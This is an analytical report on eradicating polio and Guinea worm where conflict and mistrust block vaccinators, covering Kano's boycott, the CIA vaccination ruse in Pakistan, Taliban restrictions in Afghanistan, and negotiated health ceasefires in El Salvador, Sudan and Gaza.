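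Diplomats had more success. WHO's rules limited it to dealing with the federal government, but the hold-out, Shekarau, was a state governor from the opposition. David Heymann, WHO's representative for polio eradication, contacted him directly anyway. He persuaded Shekarau to set up a panel of paediatricians that could recommend restarting vaccination, and eventually to vaccinate his own daughter in public. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, sent Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat with a northern Muslim father and a southern mother, who argued with Ahmed for four hours and won assurances from the governor of Sokoto. Gambari didn't change minds in Kano at once, but UNICEF's head in Nigeria credited him with opening a dialogue there.

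Islamic bodies helped counter the claim that the vaccine was a Western plot. Heymann had worked with Malaysia's health minister on SARS, and through him got polio onto the agenda of the October 2003 summit of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 states. The summit urged members with endemic polio, including Nigeria, to speed up their eradication efforts. Nearly all the other members had already eliminated polio with the help of the same campaign. Religious scholars then issued fatwas in favour of vaccination. A GPEI official thought the fatwas let politicians treat the dispute as a political one that they could settle with a deal.

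Kano also faced an implied penalty. In 2004 WHO was preparing advice on vaccinating travellers from infected places, and its representative in Nigeria made sure Shekarau knew that people from Kano might have to take the vaccine at the airport before going abroad, including on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. The US ambassador let Nigerian officials know that his country might adopt the same rule.

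Vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country, finally gave Shekarau a way out of the boycott. Kano's own team returned from Indonesia satisfied and recommended a manufacturer there, and UNICEF quietly diverted shipments of Indonesian vaccine to Nigeria. Shekarau could now say that he had obtained a safer product. Outsiders conceded almost nothing, because Nigeria had used Indonesian-made vaccine for years before the boycott.

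Nobody is sure which of these efforts mattered most. Several people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected a private deal among Nigerian politicians, while others thought a deal would have leaked. The boycott may also have stopped being useful to Shekarau. By then he was the only governor still refusing, and WHO could show him evidence that 80% of the world's polio paralysis originated in Kano. Barrett's model does not obviously account for a settlement like this, since its governments weigh only the costs and benefits of the disease, whereas Shekarau also needed to back down without appearing to have been wrong.

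Many parents still refused the vaccine after Kano readmitted vaccinators, and Nigeria's annual cases peaked at 1,122 in 2006, two years after the settlement. The count did not fall below 100 until 2010, when there were 21 cases.

### Hidden circulation in Borno

By 2014 the remaining virus seemed close to extinction. Nigeria reported six wild cases that year, the last in July, and in 2015 WHO took the country off its list of endemic countries. On 10 August 2016, health officials reported that the virus had paralysed two children in Borno, the north-eastern state where an Islamist insurgency had been fighting the government. Two more cases followed in September.

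Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of these viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013. The virus had been circulating for about three years in places nobody was monitoring, rather than returning from abroad. The viruses from the four cases differed enough to suggest several separate chains of infection.

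Polio can spread undetected for a while because few infections cause paralysis, but not for years if surveillance works. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, there is only about a 5% chance that 600 infections will paralyse no one. Children had very probably been paralysed in the insurgent-held areas without any doctor reporting it.

The campaign could neither vaccinate nor look for cases in those areas. About half of Borno's settlements had been out of reach during the previous two years, and 39% still were in November 2016. Two of the four paralysed children had never been vaccinated, and the other two had not completed the series. Surveillance detected all four in places the government could reach, at least two only because their families had left insurgent territory.

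*Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) had already reported a warning sign. Two of the six wild viruses found in Nigeria in 2014 differed by at least 1.5% from any known earlier one, which suggested that surveillance had missed the infections in between. Yet the standard measures of surveillance looked excellent. One of them is the rate of reported sudden paralysis in children from causes other than polio, which shows whether doctors are looking for cases. The target is 2 per 100,000 children a year, and Nigeria was finding 14.4. All eleven high-risk northern states, including Borno, met the standards. A state can meet them on average because of good results in the districts that health workers can visit.

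The response covered five countries around Lake Chad and reached more than 30 million children in northern Nigeria alone. Meanwhile, the army retook territory, and special teams reached children in areas that remained dangerous. The last wild virus was detected in September 2016, and in August 2020 an independent commission certified Africa free of wild polio.

### The 2014 emergency and its rules for travellers

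On 5 May 2014, two years before the Borno cases, WHO's director-general declared the international spread of polio a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the spread of disease between countries, this status allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations. An expert committee reviews them every few months.

The best known of these recommendations made vaccination before travel, once only a possibility for Kano's pilgrims, a standing rule for countries exporting polio. Under the 2015 version for Pakistan and Afghanistan, published in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, both governments were to ensure that all residents, and visitors staying more than four weeks, received a dose of polio vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before travelling abroad. People leaving at short notice were to get a dose by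 departure. The rule covered adults as well as children.

Vaccinating travellers reduces the number of importations but does not change R in the countries they visit. Suppose a vaccination rule stops eight of ten infected travellers from carrying the virus abroad. At R = 1.5, the chance of at least one outbreak falls from 98% to about 56%, but further importations would raise it again. At R = 0.3, the rule makes little difference. WHO cannot enforce the rule, but a destination country can demand proof of vaccination at its border.

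The emergency has been in force for more than twelve years. WHO extended the temporary recommendations again in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British guide for travellers, reports that the committee met for the forty-sixth time on 30 September and that WHO published its statement on 13 November. The statement changed the polio status of 21 countries and territories, including Niger, Indonesia and Australia. Some countries still require travellers to show a vaccination certificate.

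## How violence and a spy operation closed parts of Pakistan to vaccinators

Pakistan seemed close to eliminating polio in 2005, when it recorded 28 cases, down from about 20,000 in 1990. The count then rose to 118 in 2008 and 198 in 2011. *Vaccines on the Move and the War on Polio* (Muñoz-Blanco and Frattini, 2024) reports that almost 70% of the cases between 2004 and 2018 were in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a strip along the Afghan border with about 2% of the country's people. The Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of Islamist armed groups, had moved fighters into the area after 2001. The Pakistani army was fighting them, and the United States was attacking them with drones.

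Kano's boycott ended when one governor found a way to back down, but nobody in FATA could have reopened the whole area to vaccinators that way. Fighting, displacement, a spy scandal, bans and murders also overlapped in FATA, so it is hard to say how much harm each did.

### Fighting before the scandal

Violence was lowering vaccination rates years before the spy operation became public. Amol Verma and colleagues (2018) studied 32 districts of north-western Pakistan, scoring each district's insecurity every month from press reports of conflict deaths and injuries. The Communication Initiative's *Insecurity, Polio Vaccination Rates, and Polio Incidence in Northwest Pakistan* summarises their method. They used monthly polio cases from 2007 to 2014 and results from 666 district vaccination campaigns between 2007 and 2009, which aimed to reach about 5.7 million children. Their model compared each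 district with itself at calmer and more violent times, and allowed for changes that affected every district at once.

In violent periods, the number of children vaccinators couldn't reach was 19.7% higher than in calm ones, and the vaccination rate was 5.3% lower. Polio incidence was 73% higher in violent months (confidence interval 30% to 131%). In the unadjusted figures, the share of children campaigns missed rose about threefold, from 3.7% to 11.7%. Results also varied far more between campaigns in violent periods than in calm ones, so some campaigns probably missed a third of their children or more.

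The vaccination data end in 2009, so neither the spy scandal nor the bans can explain the drop in coverage. The polio data cover the years when the violence, the scandal and the bans overlapped, so the effects of each are harder to separate. Violent months also brought displacement and closed clinics, and the 73% includes any effect these had. Richard Sullivan told VOA that the study had shown a causal relationship, which seems a little strong for an observational study. Yirka (2018), in *Study of polio in Pakistan shows insecurity a barrier to eradication*, notes that some officials falsify vaccination records to improve their results. If they do this most in places too dangerous for supervisors to visit, the true drop in coverage was larger than 5.3%.

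Fighting also displaced people, and by 2009 more than 1.9 million Pakistanis had fled their homes, a number equal to 57% of FATA's population. The economists Muñoz-Blanco and Frattini had no figures for arrivals in each district, so they estimated them from the district's distance to FATA and the year's national total of displaced people. They compared polio in nearer and farther districts before and after 2008. When estimated arrivals rose by one standard deviation, polio incidence rose by 30% of its average. Displaced children were 17.5% less likely to be vaccinated than local ones, which probably explains much of the increase. The estimate may also include the effects of other things that spread outwards from FATA, although the economists tested for several of them, including the conflict itself.

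### The hepatitis campaign in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, a Pakistani city outside FATA. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann 2021) recounts how the agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them what the job was for. In March 2011 the team began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, and some weeks later it moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse allegedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the operation obtained any DNA.

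American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian exposed the vaccination scheme on 11 July. Pakistan sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

The operation did not involve polio, and the vaccine was, as far as anyone knows, safe. But the Pakistani Taliban had for years called polio drops a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could point to a real vaccination campaign that had been a cover for spying. A fatwa of June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi as proof. Even before the scandal, according to the London Review of Books' *Pakistan, Polio and the CIA*, people suspected vaccination campaigns of gathering intelligence for drone strikes.

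Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured the damage using data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Parents usually decide about the first polio dose in a baby's first three months, so the parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided before the news broke, while those of children born after July 2011 decided afterward. The economists compared the change in vaccination between these two groups in districts where many people had voted for Islamist parties in 2008 with the change in districts where few had. Taliban messages presumably reached more sympathetic listeners in districts with more Islamist voters. If vaccination would otherwise have moved in parallel everywhere, any extra fall in those districts is the effect of the scandal and the propaganda that followed.

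For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. Vaccination against measles and against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell by similar amounts. Districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support had a decline of 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. First polio doses fell by 2.8 points more among girls than among boys, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour that the vaccine sterilised girls. Vaccination drives had not become less frequent in districts with more Islamist support, so the decline was mainly due to parents' choices rather than a lack of vaccinators.

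The 42% looks low because the study counted only doses that an interviewer could see on the child's vaccination card. Most Pakistani children get their polio drops from teams who come to the door, and the study did not count doses from these visits that parents only remembered. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and the figure was even lower in the survey after the scandal. Parents may well exaggerate their children's vaccinations, as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue, but their evidence is stronger for a fall in recorded vaccination than for a fall in immunity to polio.

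The design also can't detect a loss of trust that was equal everywhere, and it can't fully separate the effect of the news from that of the Taliban's use of it. Vaccination fell most where people got their news from religious leaders and other informal sources instead of television and newspapers, which suggests that Taliban propaganda caused much of the decline. The survey left out FATA, where most of the polio cases were.

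The study's estimate for polio itself is weaker. One standard deviation more Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more cases per district, nearly double the average, but the data cover only 2009–2011 and 2014. They omit 2012, when Pakistan's cases fell from 198 to 58, and 2013, when they were still under 100. In its 2013 progress report on Pakistan, CDC attributes the surge of 2010 and 2011 mainly to displacement after severe floods, low routine coverage and badly run campaigns. The scandal probably made things worse in some districts, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for the national rise.

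### The bans in Waziristan

In June 2012, bans stopped polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan, two districts of FATA, and about 350,000 children lost access to the campaigns. CDC's reports attribute the bans to "local authorities", while The Communication Initiative attributes them to the local Taliban.

The effect on immunity appeared quickly. Doctors investigate every child with sudden paralysis, and the vaccination histories of those who turn out not to have polio serve as a rough sample of all children. In FATA, the share of sampled children who had never received a dose rose from 17% in 2012 to 52% in 2013. The sample was small, since doctors investigated only 149 paralysed children there in 2012, and only some of them were in the age group concerned.

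Even if one dose had protected every child who got it, R would have been about 1 when 17% of children were unprotected (0.17 × 6) and about 3 when 52% were. Nationally, 92% of sampled children had received at least four doses in 2013, so Waziristan was a clear case of the weakest-link problem.

FATA accounted for 36 of the country's 52 wild polio cases in the first nine months of 2013. A strain descended from the oral vaccine also reached FATA after emerging in Balochistan, to the south, where routine vaccination was poor. By September 2013 it had paralysed 30 children in FATA, mostly in places closed to vaccinators.

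### Attacks on vaccinators

A campaign of killings began with an attack in Karachi in July 2012, and coordinated attacks in several districts followed that December. CDC counted 22 polio workers and four police officers killed by late 2013. National Geographic (2015) reported in March 2015 that 63 health workers and guards had been killed in the previous two years.

*Collateral damage from violent incidents* (Badizadegan and Thompson, 2025) gives the most complete count, combining terrorism and aid-worker databases, news searches and the records of a fund that compensates polio workers' families. Between 1998 and the end of 2024, it found 362 violent incidents connected with polio vaccination worldwide, in which 359 people were killed, 358 injured and 179 kidnapped. Pakistan accounted for 497 of the 717 killed or injured. The worst year was 2014, with 64 deaths, and 2024 had the second-highest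 number of incidents, with 40 deaths. These are minimum figures because databases miss incidents, and they can't be converted into a risk per worker because nobody knows how many people were working in each place.

Badizadegan and Thompson connect the increase in Pakistan with the CIA operation. The timing only partly supports this, because the killings began a year after the operation was exposed and a month after the Waziristan bans. They could equally have been part of the Taliban's war with the state, whose most exposed employees were the door-to-door vaccinators. The Atlantic Council's *How terrorism imperils Pakistan's polio eradication efforts* still names the Pakistani Taliban and its allies as the main attackers. Separatist fighters in Balochistan rarely target vaccination teams, but they block the roads used to deliver vaccine.

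### The 2014 peak and the virus abroad

Pakistan recorded 306 wild polio cases in 2014, more than three times its 2013 total and 85% of the world's cases. *Progress Toward Polio Eradication* (Hagan, Wassilak and colleagues, 2015) reports that 56% of the patients in Pakistan had never received a dose of vaccine, compared with 18% in Afghanistan and none in Nigeria.

The 2014 surge in cases began before the army's June offensive in Waziristan. Pakistan recorded 59 cases between January and March, normally the low season, which was more than in the first nine months of 2013. Two years without vaccination in Waziristan are the more likely cause. The offensive then drove much of the population into other districts, and infected children carried the virus with them.

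By then the virus had spread abroad. Genetic sequencing linked Pakistani virus to an outbreak in 2013 and 2014 that paralysed 36 children in Syria, during its civil war, and two in Iraq. Related viruses circulated in Egypt, Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Every wild case in Afghanistan in the first nine months of 2013 came from virus that originated in FATA. In 2014, the virus behind 24 of the 28 Afghan cases originated in FATA or elsewhere in Pakistan.

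### What the responses achieved

In January 2013, the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama about the Abbottabad operation. The White House announced in 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover for gathering intelligence or genetic material. The promise covered only the CIA, and parents in Peshawar could not check it. It also came late, since the Pakistani Taliban had offered in April 2013 to leave vaccination alone if nobody used it for spying and the vaccine met Islamic rules, but attacks peaked the following year.

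Trust seems to have begun recovering earlier, and for local reasons. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found a smaller decline in vaccination among children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators started working with religious leaders and carrying fatwas and videos that endorsed the vaccine. They acknowledge that this timing does not prove the clerics' help worked.

The army's offensive did far more to restore access in Waziristan. About 250,000 children under five left the area before and during the offensive. The ban had been keeping vaccinators from an estimated 300,000. Vaccination posts along the roads reached 550,000 children of all ages, and teams could afterwards work in Waziristan itself. Pakistan had 22 cases in the first three months of 2015, down from 59 a year before. Vaccinators reached these children because the offensive drove their families from their homes, which a health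 ministry could hardly plan for.

The programme has run vaccination posts on transit routes since April 2012, with teams at bus stops, bridges, borders and shrines stopping passing families to vaccinate their children. There are about 500 such posts, and in 2018 they reached 1.7 million children. Muñoz-Blanco and Frattini estimate that the posts near southern FATA made displaced children about 12.6% more likely to be vaccinated, which would close much of the gap they found between displaced and local children. The posts cannot reach children whose families stay in areas closed to vaccinators.

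Pakistan relies mostly on local women to reach families at home. In 2014, around 110,000 Lady Health Workers were visiting households, each responsible for about 150 homes, and they also staff most vaccination drives. They know the families, and mothers can let them in where custom would keep out a strange man. The work also puts them in danger. Badizadegan and Thompson could establish the sex of 247 of the people killed, 50 of whom were women, and they suspect that many sexual assaults go unreported.

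Police escorts give vaccination teams some protection, but CDC thought that escorts, unannounced campaigns and fewer house visits had probably made vaccination less thorough. Supervisors had cancelled the surveys that would have measured this. In Badizadegan and Thompson's count, police and other security staff make up 28% of the people killed, injured or kidnapped in attacks, which the two researchers take as a sign that escorts have a limited deterrent effect. A fair test would need to count the attacks that escorts prevented, which hardly anyone records.

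These measures and better campaign management brought Pakistan down to eight cases in 2017 and 12 in 2018, according to *Exploring Knowledge and Perceptions of Polio Disease and Its Immunization*. Yirka's inference from the Verma study, that polio will last until the armed conflict ends, therefore looks too pessimistic. But in April 2019, on the second day of a national campaign, a crowd in Peshawar claimed that the vaccine had harmed children, and the story spread so widely that the campaign stopped. Pakistan had 147 cases that year. In 2022 it was down to 20 by the time of the study's count, all in the Waziristan area.

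### Case counts at the end of 2026

Pakistan had 31 of the world's 52 wild polio cases in 2025 and Afghanistan had the other 21, according to WHO figures in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026). By late October 2026, Pakistan had seven cases that year and Afghanistan had 42.

Pakistan's polio programme reports that transmission has declined since 2025 but persists in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the north-western province that absorbed FATA in 2018. Eight of the first ten cases of 2026 occurred there. The virus is also present outside the north-west. In October Karachi had its first case in nearly two years, and Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 7th polio case of 2026* (2026) says the city's environmental samples still contained wild virus.

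Afghan authorities blame Afghanistan's increase in polio cases mainly on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. The head of public health in Nangarhar, an eastern border province, gave this explanation in August for six new cases there and in neighbouring Kunar, according to Xinhua's *6 new polio cases confirmed in E. Afghanistan amid returnee influx* (2026).

The idea is plausible, since virus from Pakistan caused most Afghan cases in 2014. The locations of the cases fit too. News reports between mid-August and late October gave locations for 23 Afghan cases, and 19 were in provinces that border Pakistan, including eight in Kandahar and seven in Nangarhar. Of the other four, two were in Herat, on the Iranian border, one was in Kabul and one was in Baghlan, in the north.

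But Afghanistan's border provinces have had their own polio problems for years. Almost half of the country's 2014 cases were in Kandahar, and *Progress in Access and Oral Polio Vaccine Coverage* reports that 83% of its cases in the first half of 2020 were in areas vaccinators couldn't reach, up from 50% in 2015. A map of cases wouldn't reliably show whether the virus had crossed the border recently or had been there all along.

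The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because Pakistan's cases fell by about 60%, from 31 in 2025 to 12 by early December 2026. If infections fell in proportion, the number of returnees would have had to more than double to bring in as many infections as before. Cases are only a rough guide to infections, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. Returnees could also have contributed without carrying the virus, by adding unvaccinated children to crowded settlements, as displaced families seem to have done in Pakistan after 2008.

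The Taliban have also restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, so they have an obvious interest in an explanation that blames another country.

Genetic sequencing, which was used to trace poliovirus exported from Nigeria, could largely settle the matter by showing whether the Afghan viruses of 2026 descend from recent Pakistani ones or from Afghan viruses of 2025. The Atlantic Council reports the same genetic cluster on both sides of the Chaman crossing, between Quetta in Pakistan and Kandahar, which shows that the virus crosses the border but not in which direction. Pakistan's programme linked its tenth case of 2026 genetically to the strain circulating in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Xinhua's reports on the Afghan cases cite no genetic evidence for the claim about refugees.

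## How access is negotiated with armed groups

In Waziristan, vaccinators reached most children only after an army offensive had driven their families out. In several other wars, health agencies have persuaded the fighters to let them in, usually through a health ceasefire, a pause in the fighting for vaccination or treatment. Pauses of a day or so are often called "days of tranquillity".

### Who asks and who guarantees

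An outsider usually proposes a pause in fighting. James Grant, who ran UNICEF (the UN children's agency), did so in El Salvador, former US President Jimmy Carter in Sudan, and WHO and UNICEF together in Gaza.

The warring sides need not sign an agreement with each other, because each can make its promise to a go-between. *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador* (Aust and Goens) collects accounts of how this worked there. The Catholic archbishop assured President José Napoleón Duarte that the guerrillas would hold their fire, and Duarte ordered his own troops to do the same. A 1985 report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* called the result an undeclared truce.

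A go-between can pass on a promise but can't enforce it. Accounts of the agreements in El Salvador, Sudan and Gaza mention no penalty for breaking them. The main deterrents are probably that the other side can call off the next round and that whoever fires on a vaccination queue gets the blame. If vaccinators work zone by zone, as they did in Gaza, fighting in one place need not stop the whole campaign.

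Polio vaccination takes at least two rounds, weeks apart, because a single dose of oral vaccine often fails to produce immunity. Organisers therefore need several short pauses in fighting more than one long one. Where they doubt that an area will stay open, they can give extra doses at shorter intervals. *Approaches to Vaccination Among Populations in Areas of Conflict* lists Angola, Nigeria and Afghanistan among the countries where vaccinators have entered quickly during lulls, a method some of them call "hit and run".

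The government and the armed group each get protection for the children in their own territory, and some public credit. President Duarte opened the Salvadoran campaign on television holding the first child, and guerrillas gave some of the vaccinations.

### El Salvador from 1985

The government of El Salvador fought the FMLN, a guerrilla movement, from 1980 to 1992. James Grant of UNICEF proposed a pause in the fighting to vaccinate children to President Duarte in July 1984, and the talks took more than six months, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. Organisers briefed the guerrillas' representatives at length, and field commanders then judged for themselves whether a truce was safe. A bishop who worked with both sides recalled that each side at first suspected the plan would help the other.

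Fighting stopped on three Sundays in 1985: 3 February, 3 March and 21 April. Health workers vaccinated children under five against polio and five other diseases, reaching 217,000 on the first Sunday, 265,000 on the second and 241,000 on the third. The national press reported no disruption at any vaccination post in the first two rounds.

Aust and Goens give a total of 720,000 children, but this seems to be the sum of the three days' attendance, which counts many children more than once. The Los Angeles Times put the target at 400,000 children. On that figure, 54% came on the first day, 66% on the second and 60% on the third. If families had attended at random each day, 94% of children would have had at least one dose but only 22% all three. If the same families came every time, a third of children got nothing. The truth was presumably somewhere in between, and either way three Sundays could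 not give most children a full course.

The truces therefore had to continue. UNICEF USA's *Negotiating Ceasefires to Save Children's Lives* reports that the two sides repeated them every year for six years, until the war ended, and that 80% of Salvadoran children were immunised.

### The Guinea worm ceasefire in Sudan

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking pond water that contains infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. There is no vaccine or cure, but villagers can protect themselves by straining their water through fine cloth.

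In 1994 Sudan reported a third of the world's Guinea worm cases, mostly from the south, where the government had been fighting rebels since 1983. Former US president Jimmy Carter was mediating in the war, and his charity, the Carter Center, was leading the campaign to eradicate the disease. According to Pavey's *Historic Cease-fire Gave Guinea Worm Program the Break It Needed*, President Omar al-Bashir resisted a truce because he would lose a military advantage. Bashir relented on 27 March 1995, after the rebel leader John Garang had agreed, on condition that nobody used the pause to build up forces.

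The truce was to last two months, and in May both sides said they were willing to extend it by another two. Hopkins and Withers, who both worked on the campaign, say in *Sudan's War and Eradication of Dracunculiasis* that it lasted four months, while Pavey says about six.

A month into the truce, health officials from both sides met in the southern city of Juba and exchanged maps of infected villages. CDC's *Implementation of Health Initiatives During a Cease-Fire* (1995) reports that by 13 June health workers had visited 2,028 villages, at least 651 of which had no earlier record of the disease. The workers had also handed out 87,703 cloth filters and vaccinated at least 30,865 children against polio.

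A truce of a few months could not have ended transmission by itself, since Guinea worm takes a year to emerge. Its more lasting effect was to change the campaign's plan to wait until the war ended before tackling Sudan. In 1996, without a ceasefire, the programme distributed more filters than it had in 1995.

By 2002 Hopkins and Withers thought that further truces were useful only as steps towards ending the war. They quoted a village elder in the Nuba Mountains who had told an aid worker, "If this war continues, it will mean nothing." Sudan's share of the world's remaining cases had risen to 78% in 2001 as other countries cleared the disease. About 2,500 Sudanese villages with a history of it were out of reach.

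In 2006, the year after the war ended, Southern Sudan still had 20,851 cases, 98% of the world's total (Logora 2025, *South Sudan's journey to defeat Guinea Worm Disease*). Cases have since fallen by more than 99.9%, which supports the view that peace mattered more than any truce. But Hopkins and Withers had expected three to five years of peace to be enough, and South Sudan had still not eliminated the disease almost twenty years after the war. In that time it has had civil unrest, and the worm has also turned up in dogs and wild cats.

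### The Gaza pauses

In July 2024 laboratories confirmed poliovirus derived from the oral vaccine in Gaza's sewage. Vaccination coverage there had dropped from 99.6% in 2022 to below 90% in early 2024, after the war between Israel and Hamas began. On 16 August Gaza's health ministry confirmed that polio had paralysed a ten-month-old, the territory's first such case in more than 25 years. WHO and UNICEF appealed the same day for a seven-day pause in the fighting to vaccinate 640,000 children under ten in two rounds.

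The negotiators have not published a record of their talks, so *Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts* (Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from public statements and press reports. WHO's local office negotiated with the Israeli body that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, while UN officials and other intermediaries dealt with Hamas. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly pressed Israel directly. Sabahelzain and colleagues think his pressure was probably decisive, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside the talks.

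Israel was refusing a general ceasefire until Hamas released its hostages, but it agreed to pause fighting from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. for three days in central Gaza, then in the south, then in the north. The vaccination campaigns in September and November reached more than 550,000 children, about 86% of the target, while the war continued.

### Afghanistan before and after the Taliban's victory

UNICEF USA reports that in 2007 UNICEF brokered a three-day ceasefire in Afghanistan, during which vaccinators reached 1.4 million children. Later arrangements were more local and less reliable. *Progress in Access and Oral Polio Vaccine Coverage Among Children* (Sabawoon, Seino and colleagues, 2024) describes districts that were open for one campaign and closed for the next. In some places the Taliban let vaccinators in only if it could choose the staff, or if the programme's supervisors stayed away.

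In May 2018 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in the south but still allowed families to bring children to fixed sites. From April to September 2019 they banned polio campaigns throughout the country. The number of children out of reach rose from about 107,000 in September 2017 to 4.9 million in August 2019, roughly half of all Afghan children under five. Sabawoon and colleagues say the Taliban leadership wanted to stop its enemies from gathering intelligence and to challenge the government's authority, and was not opposed to the vaccine itself.

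The Taliban took control of all of Afghanistan in August 2021. In the first national polio campaign under their rule, that November, vaccinators officially had access to every child, and they reached 2.4 million children who had missed every campaign for three years. But in many areas that the Taliban had held during the war, families still had to bring their children to a mosque or a vaccination post.

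Where children are vaccinated makes a large difference to coverage. Afghan vaccinators mark each vaccinated child's finger with ink, and independent monitors later visit households and count the marks. CDC's *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication — Afghanistan* (Hardy, Rathee and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 house-to-house teams reached 90% to 97% of children, compared with 68% to 81% at mosques and 68% to 75% at fixed posts.

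Some of that gap could be due to the districts rather than the method, since the Taliban insisted on mosques and posts in places that were already hard to work in. A better comparison comes from June 2024, when the Taliban authorities permitted house-to-house vaccination nationwide for the first time in about seven years. In the South Region, which includes Kandahar and Helmand, coverage had ranged from 19% to 77% earlier that year with fixed sites only. In June and July it was 89% to 91%.

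The authorities reversed the decision within months, and by October house-to-house campaigns had stopped. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* attributes the halt to "security concerns" and warns that fixed sites often miss younger children. Mothers have to carry babies to these sites, and the Taliban have restricted women's movement outside the home. House-to-house teams without women also have trouble reaching young children, because custom keeps male strangers out of homes, as it does in parts of Pakistan.

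### The rules in 2026

Vaccination in Afghanistan still relied on fixed sites in 2026. For a campaign in April, the programme placed vaccination points close to people's homes and used 42,000 vaccinators (GPEI, *Pakistan and Afghanistan unite to protect millions of children*, 2026). In November the Taliban's health minister launched a drive to vaccinate 12.8 million children and urged parents to take part (Xinhua, *Afghanistan launches anti-polio campaign to vaccinate 12.8 mln children*, 2026). The Taliban authorities publicly support vaccination, and the dispute is over how to deliver it.

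Outside experts keep asking for house-to-house access while trying to make the fixed sites work better. GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026) reports that the polio programme's technical advisory group met in May and concluded that current methods in the South Region were not good enough for eradication. The group also praised campaigns in the East Region for helping to suppress the virus there.

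In early December, health workers told reporters that the Taliban had barred women from vaccination drives in at least four provinces, including Kabul and Herat. Rukhshana Media's *Taliban ban women from polio vaccination campaigns* (2026) reports that officials asked the women to name male relatives to replace them. The health ministry had not commented, and nobody outside it knew how many provinces the order covered. The Taliban had imposed similar bans at least twice since 2021.

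WHO says the lack of house-to-house visits and of women vaccinators has helped make the south the main centre of transmission. The restrictions can't fully explain the rise in Afghan cases, from 21 in 2025 to 50 by late November 2026, because vaccinators worked without house-to-house access in both years. But their effect may grow over time as more children are born whom the fixed sites miss.

### Recognition, rearming and the price of access

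Governments often object that negotiating with an armed group makes it look like a legitimate authority. UN agencies have a related difficulty, because they have to respect the recognised government's sovereignty even in territory it doesn't control. El Salvador's unsigned truce was one way around this, and dividing the work between organisations is another. In Sudan's more recent war, UNICEF has concentrated on government-held areas, while the charity Save the Children works in remote regions held by the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the government.

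A pause can also give an enemy time to rearm, and the risk grows with the length of the pause. Nobody can move much of an army in nine hours while the fighting continues in the next zone, but they could in four months. Bashir's condition shows that he took the risk seriously. Accounts of the Sudan ceasefire don't describe anyone checking whether the two sides kept to it.

The third objection is that negotiation teaches armed groups to demand concessions in return for access. There is some evidence for this in Afghanistan, where the Taliban used access to gain control over staffing and supervision. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that three leaders of UN polio teams had to leave the country between 2018 and 2023 after disagreements with government counterparts, although that period covers both the previous government and the Taliban's.

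Armed groups are not the only ones who interfere in the choice of vaccinators. WHO documents quoted in Arab News' *The world nearly beat polio* describe local government authorities and others doing so in Kandahar in 2017, with the result that some vaccinators were under age or illiterate.

Refusing to negotiate would not take away an armed group's power to block access, since a group that controls the roads already knows it can close them. In El Salvador the truces recurred for years, and published accounts don't mention either side raising its demands. A health agency also could not have encouraged the Taliban's main wartime aims, which were to keep out spies and undermine the government, by paying for access.

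### Whether pauses raise coverage

Nobody seems to have published a systematic review of health ceasefires. The closest is *The impact of armed conflict on vaccination coverage*, a review of research from 1985 to 2025, in which 85% of the studies found lower coverage during conflict. Studies of national figures found clear declines more consistently than studies of individual households. The review shows that war reduces vaccination, but not that a one-day ceasefire restores it, since one day without fighting doesn't reopen clinics.

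The evidence on pauses is mostly counts of children vaccinated, with no estimate of how many the programme would have reached without a pause. Sudan's filter distribution in 1996 shows that this number can be large. Failed negotiations also leave fewer records than successful ones, so the published cases probably make pauses look more reliable than they are.

There is little sign that pauses shorten wars. In a radio address in April 1985, Duarte asked why the two sides could not stop the war if they could stop fighting for one day. The war lasted until 1992. Sudan's war continued for ten years after the Guinea worm ceasefire, and Sabahelzain and colleagues accept that polio pauses don't typically lead to lasting peace.

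### What makes an agreement possible

Sabahelzain and colleagues compare polio vaccination in Gaza with stalled efforts to repair its water and sewage systems. Both would have protected children in Gaza and Israel. About 175,000 Israeli children were unvaccinated against polio, according to Israeli news reports, and the army offered the vaccine to soldiers returning from Gaza. Dirty water also spreads disease across the border, so a shared danger to children can't by itself explain why only the vaccinators got a pause in the fighting.

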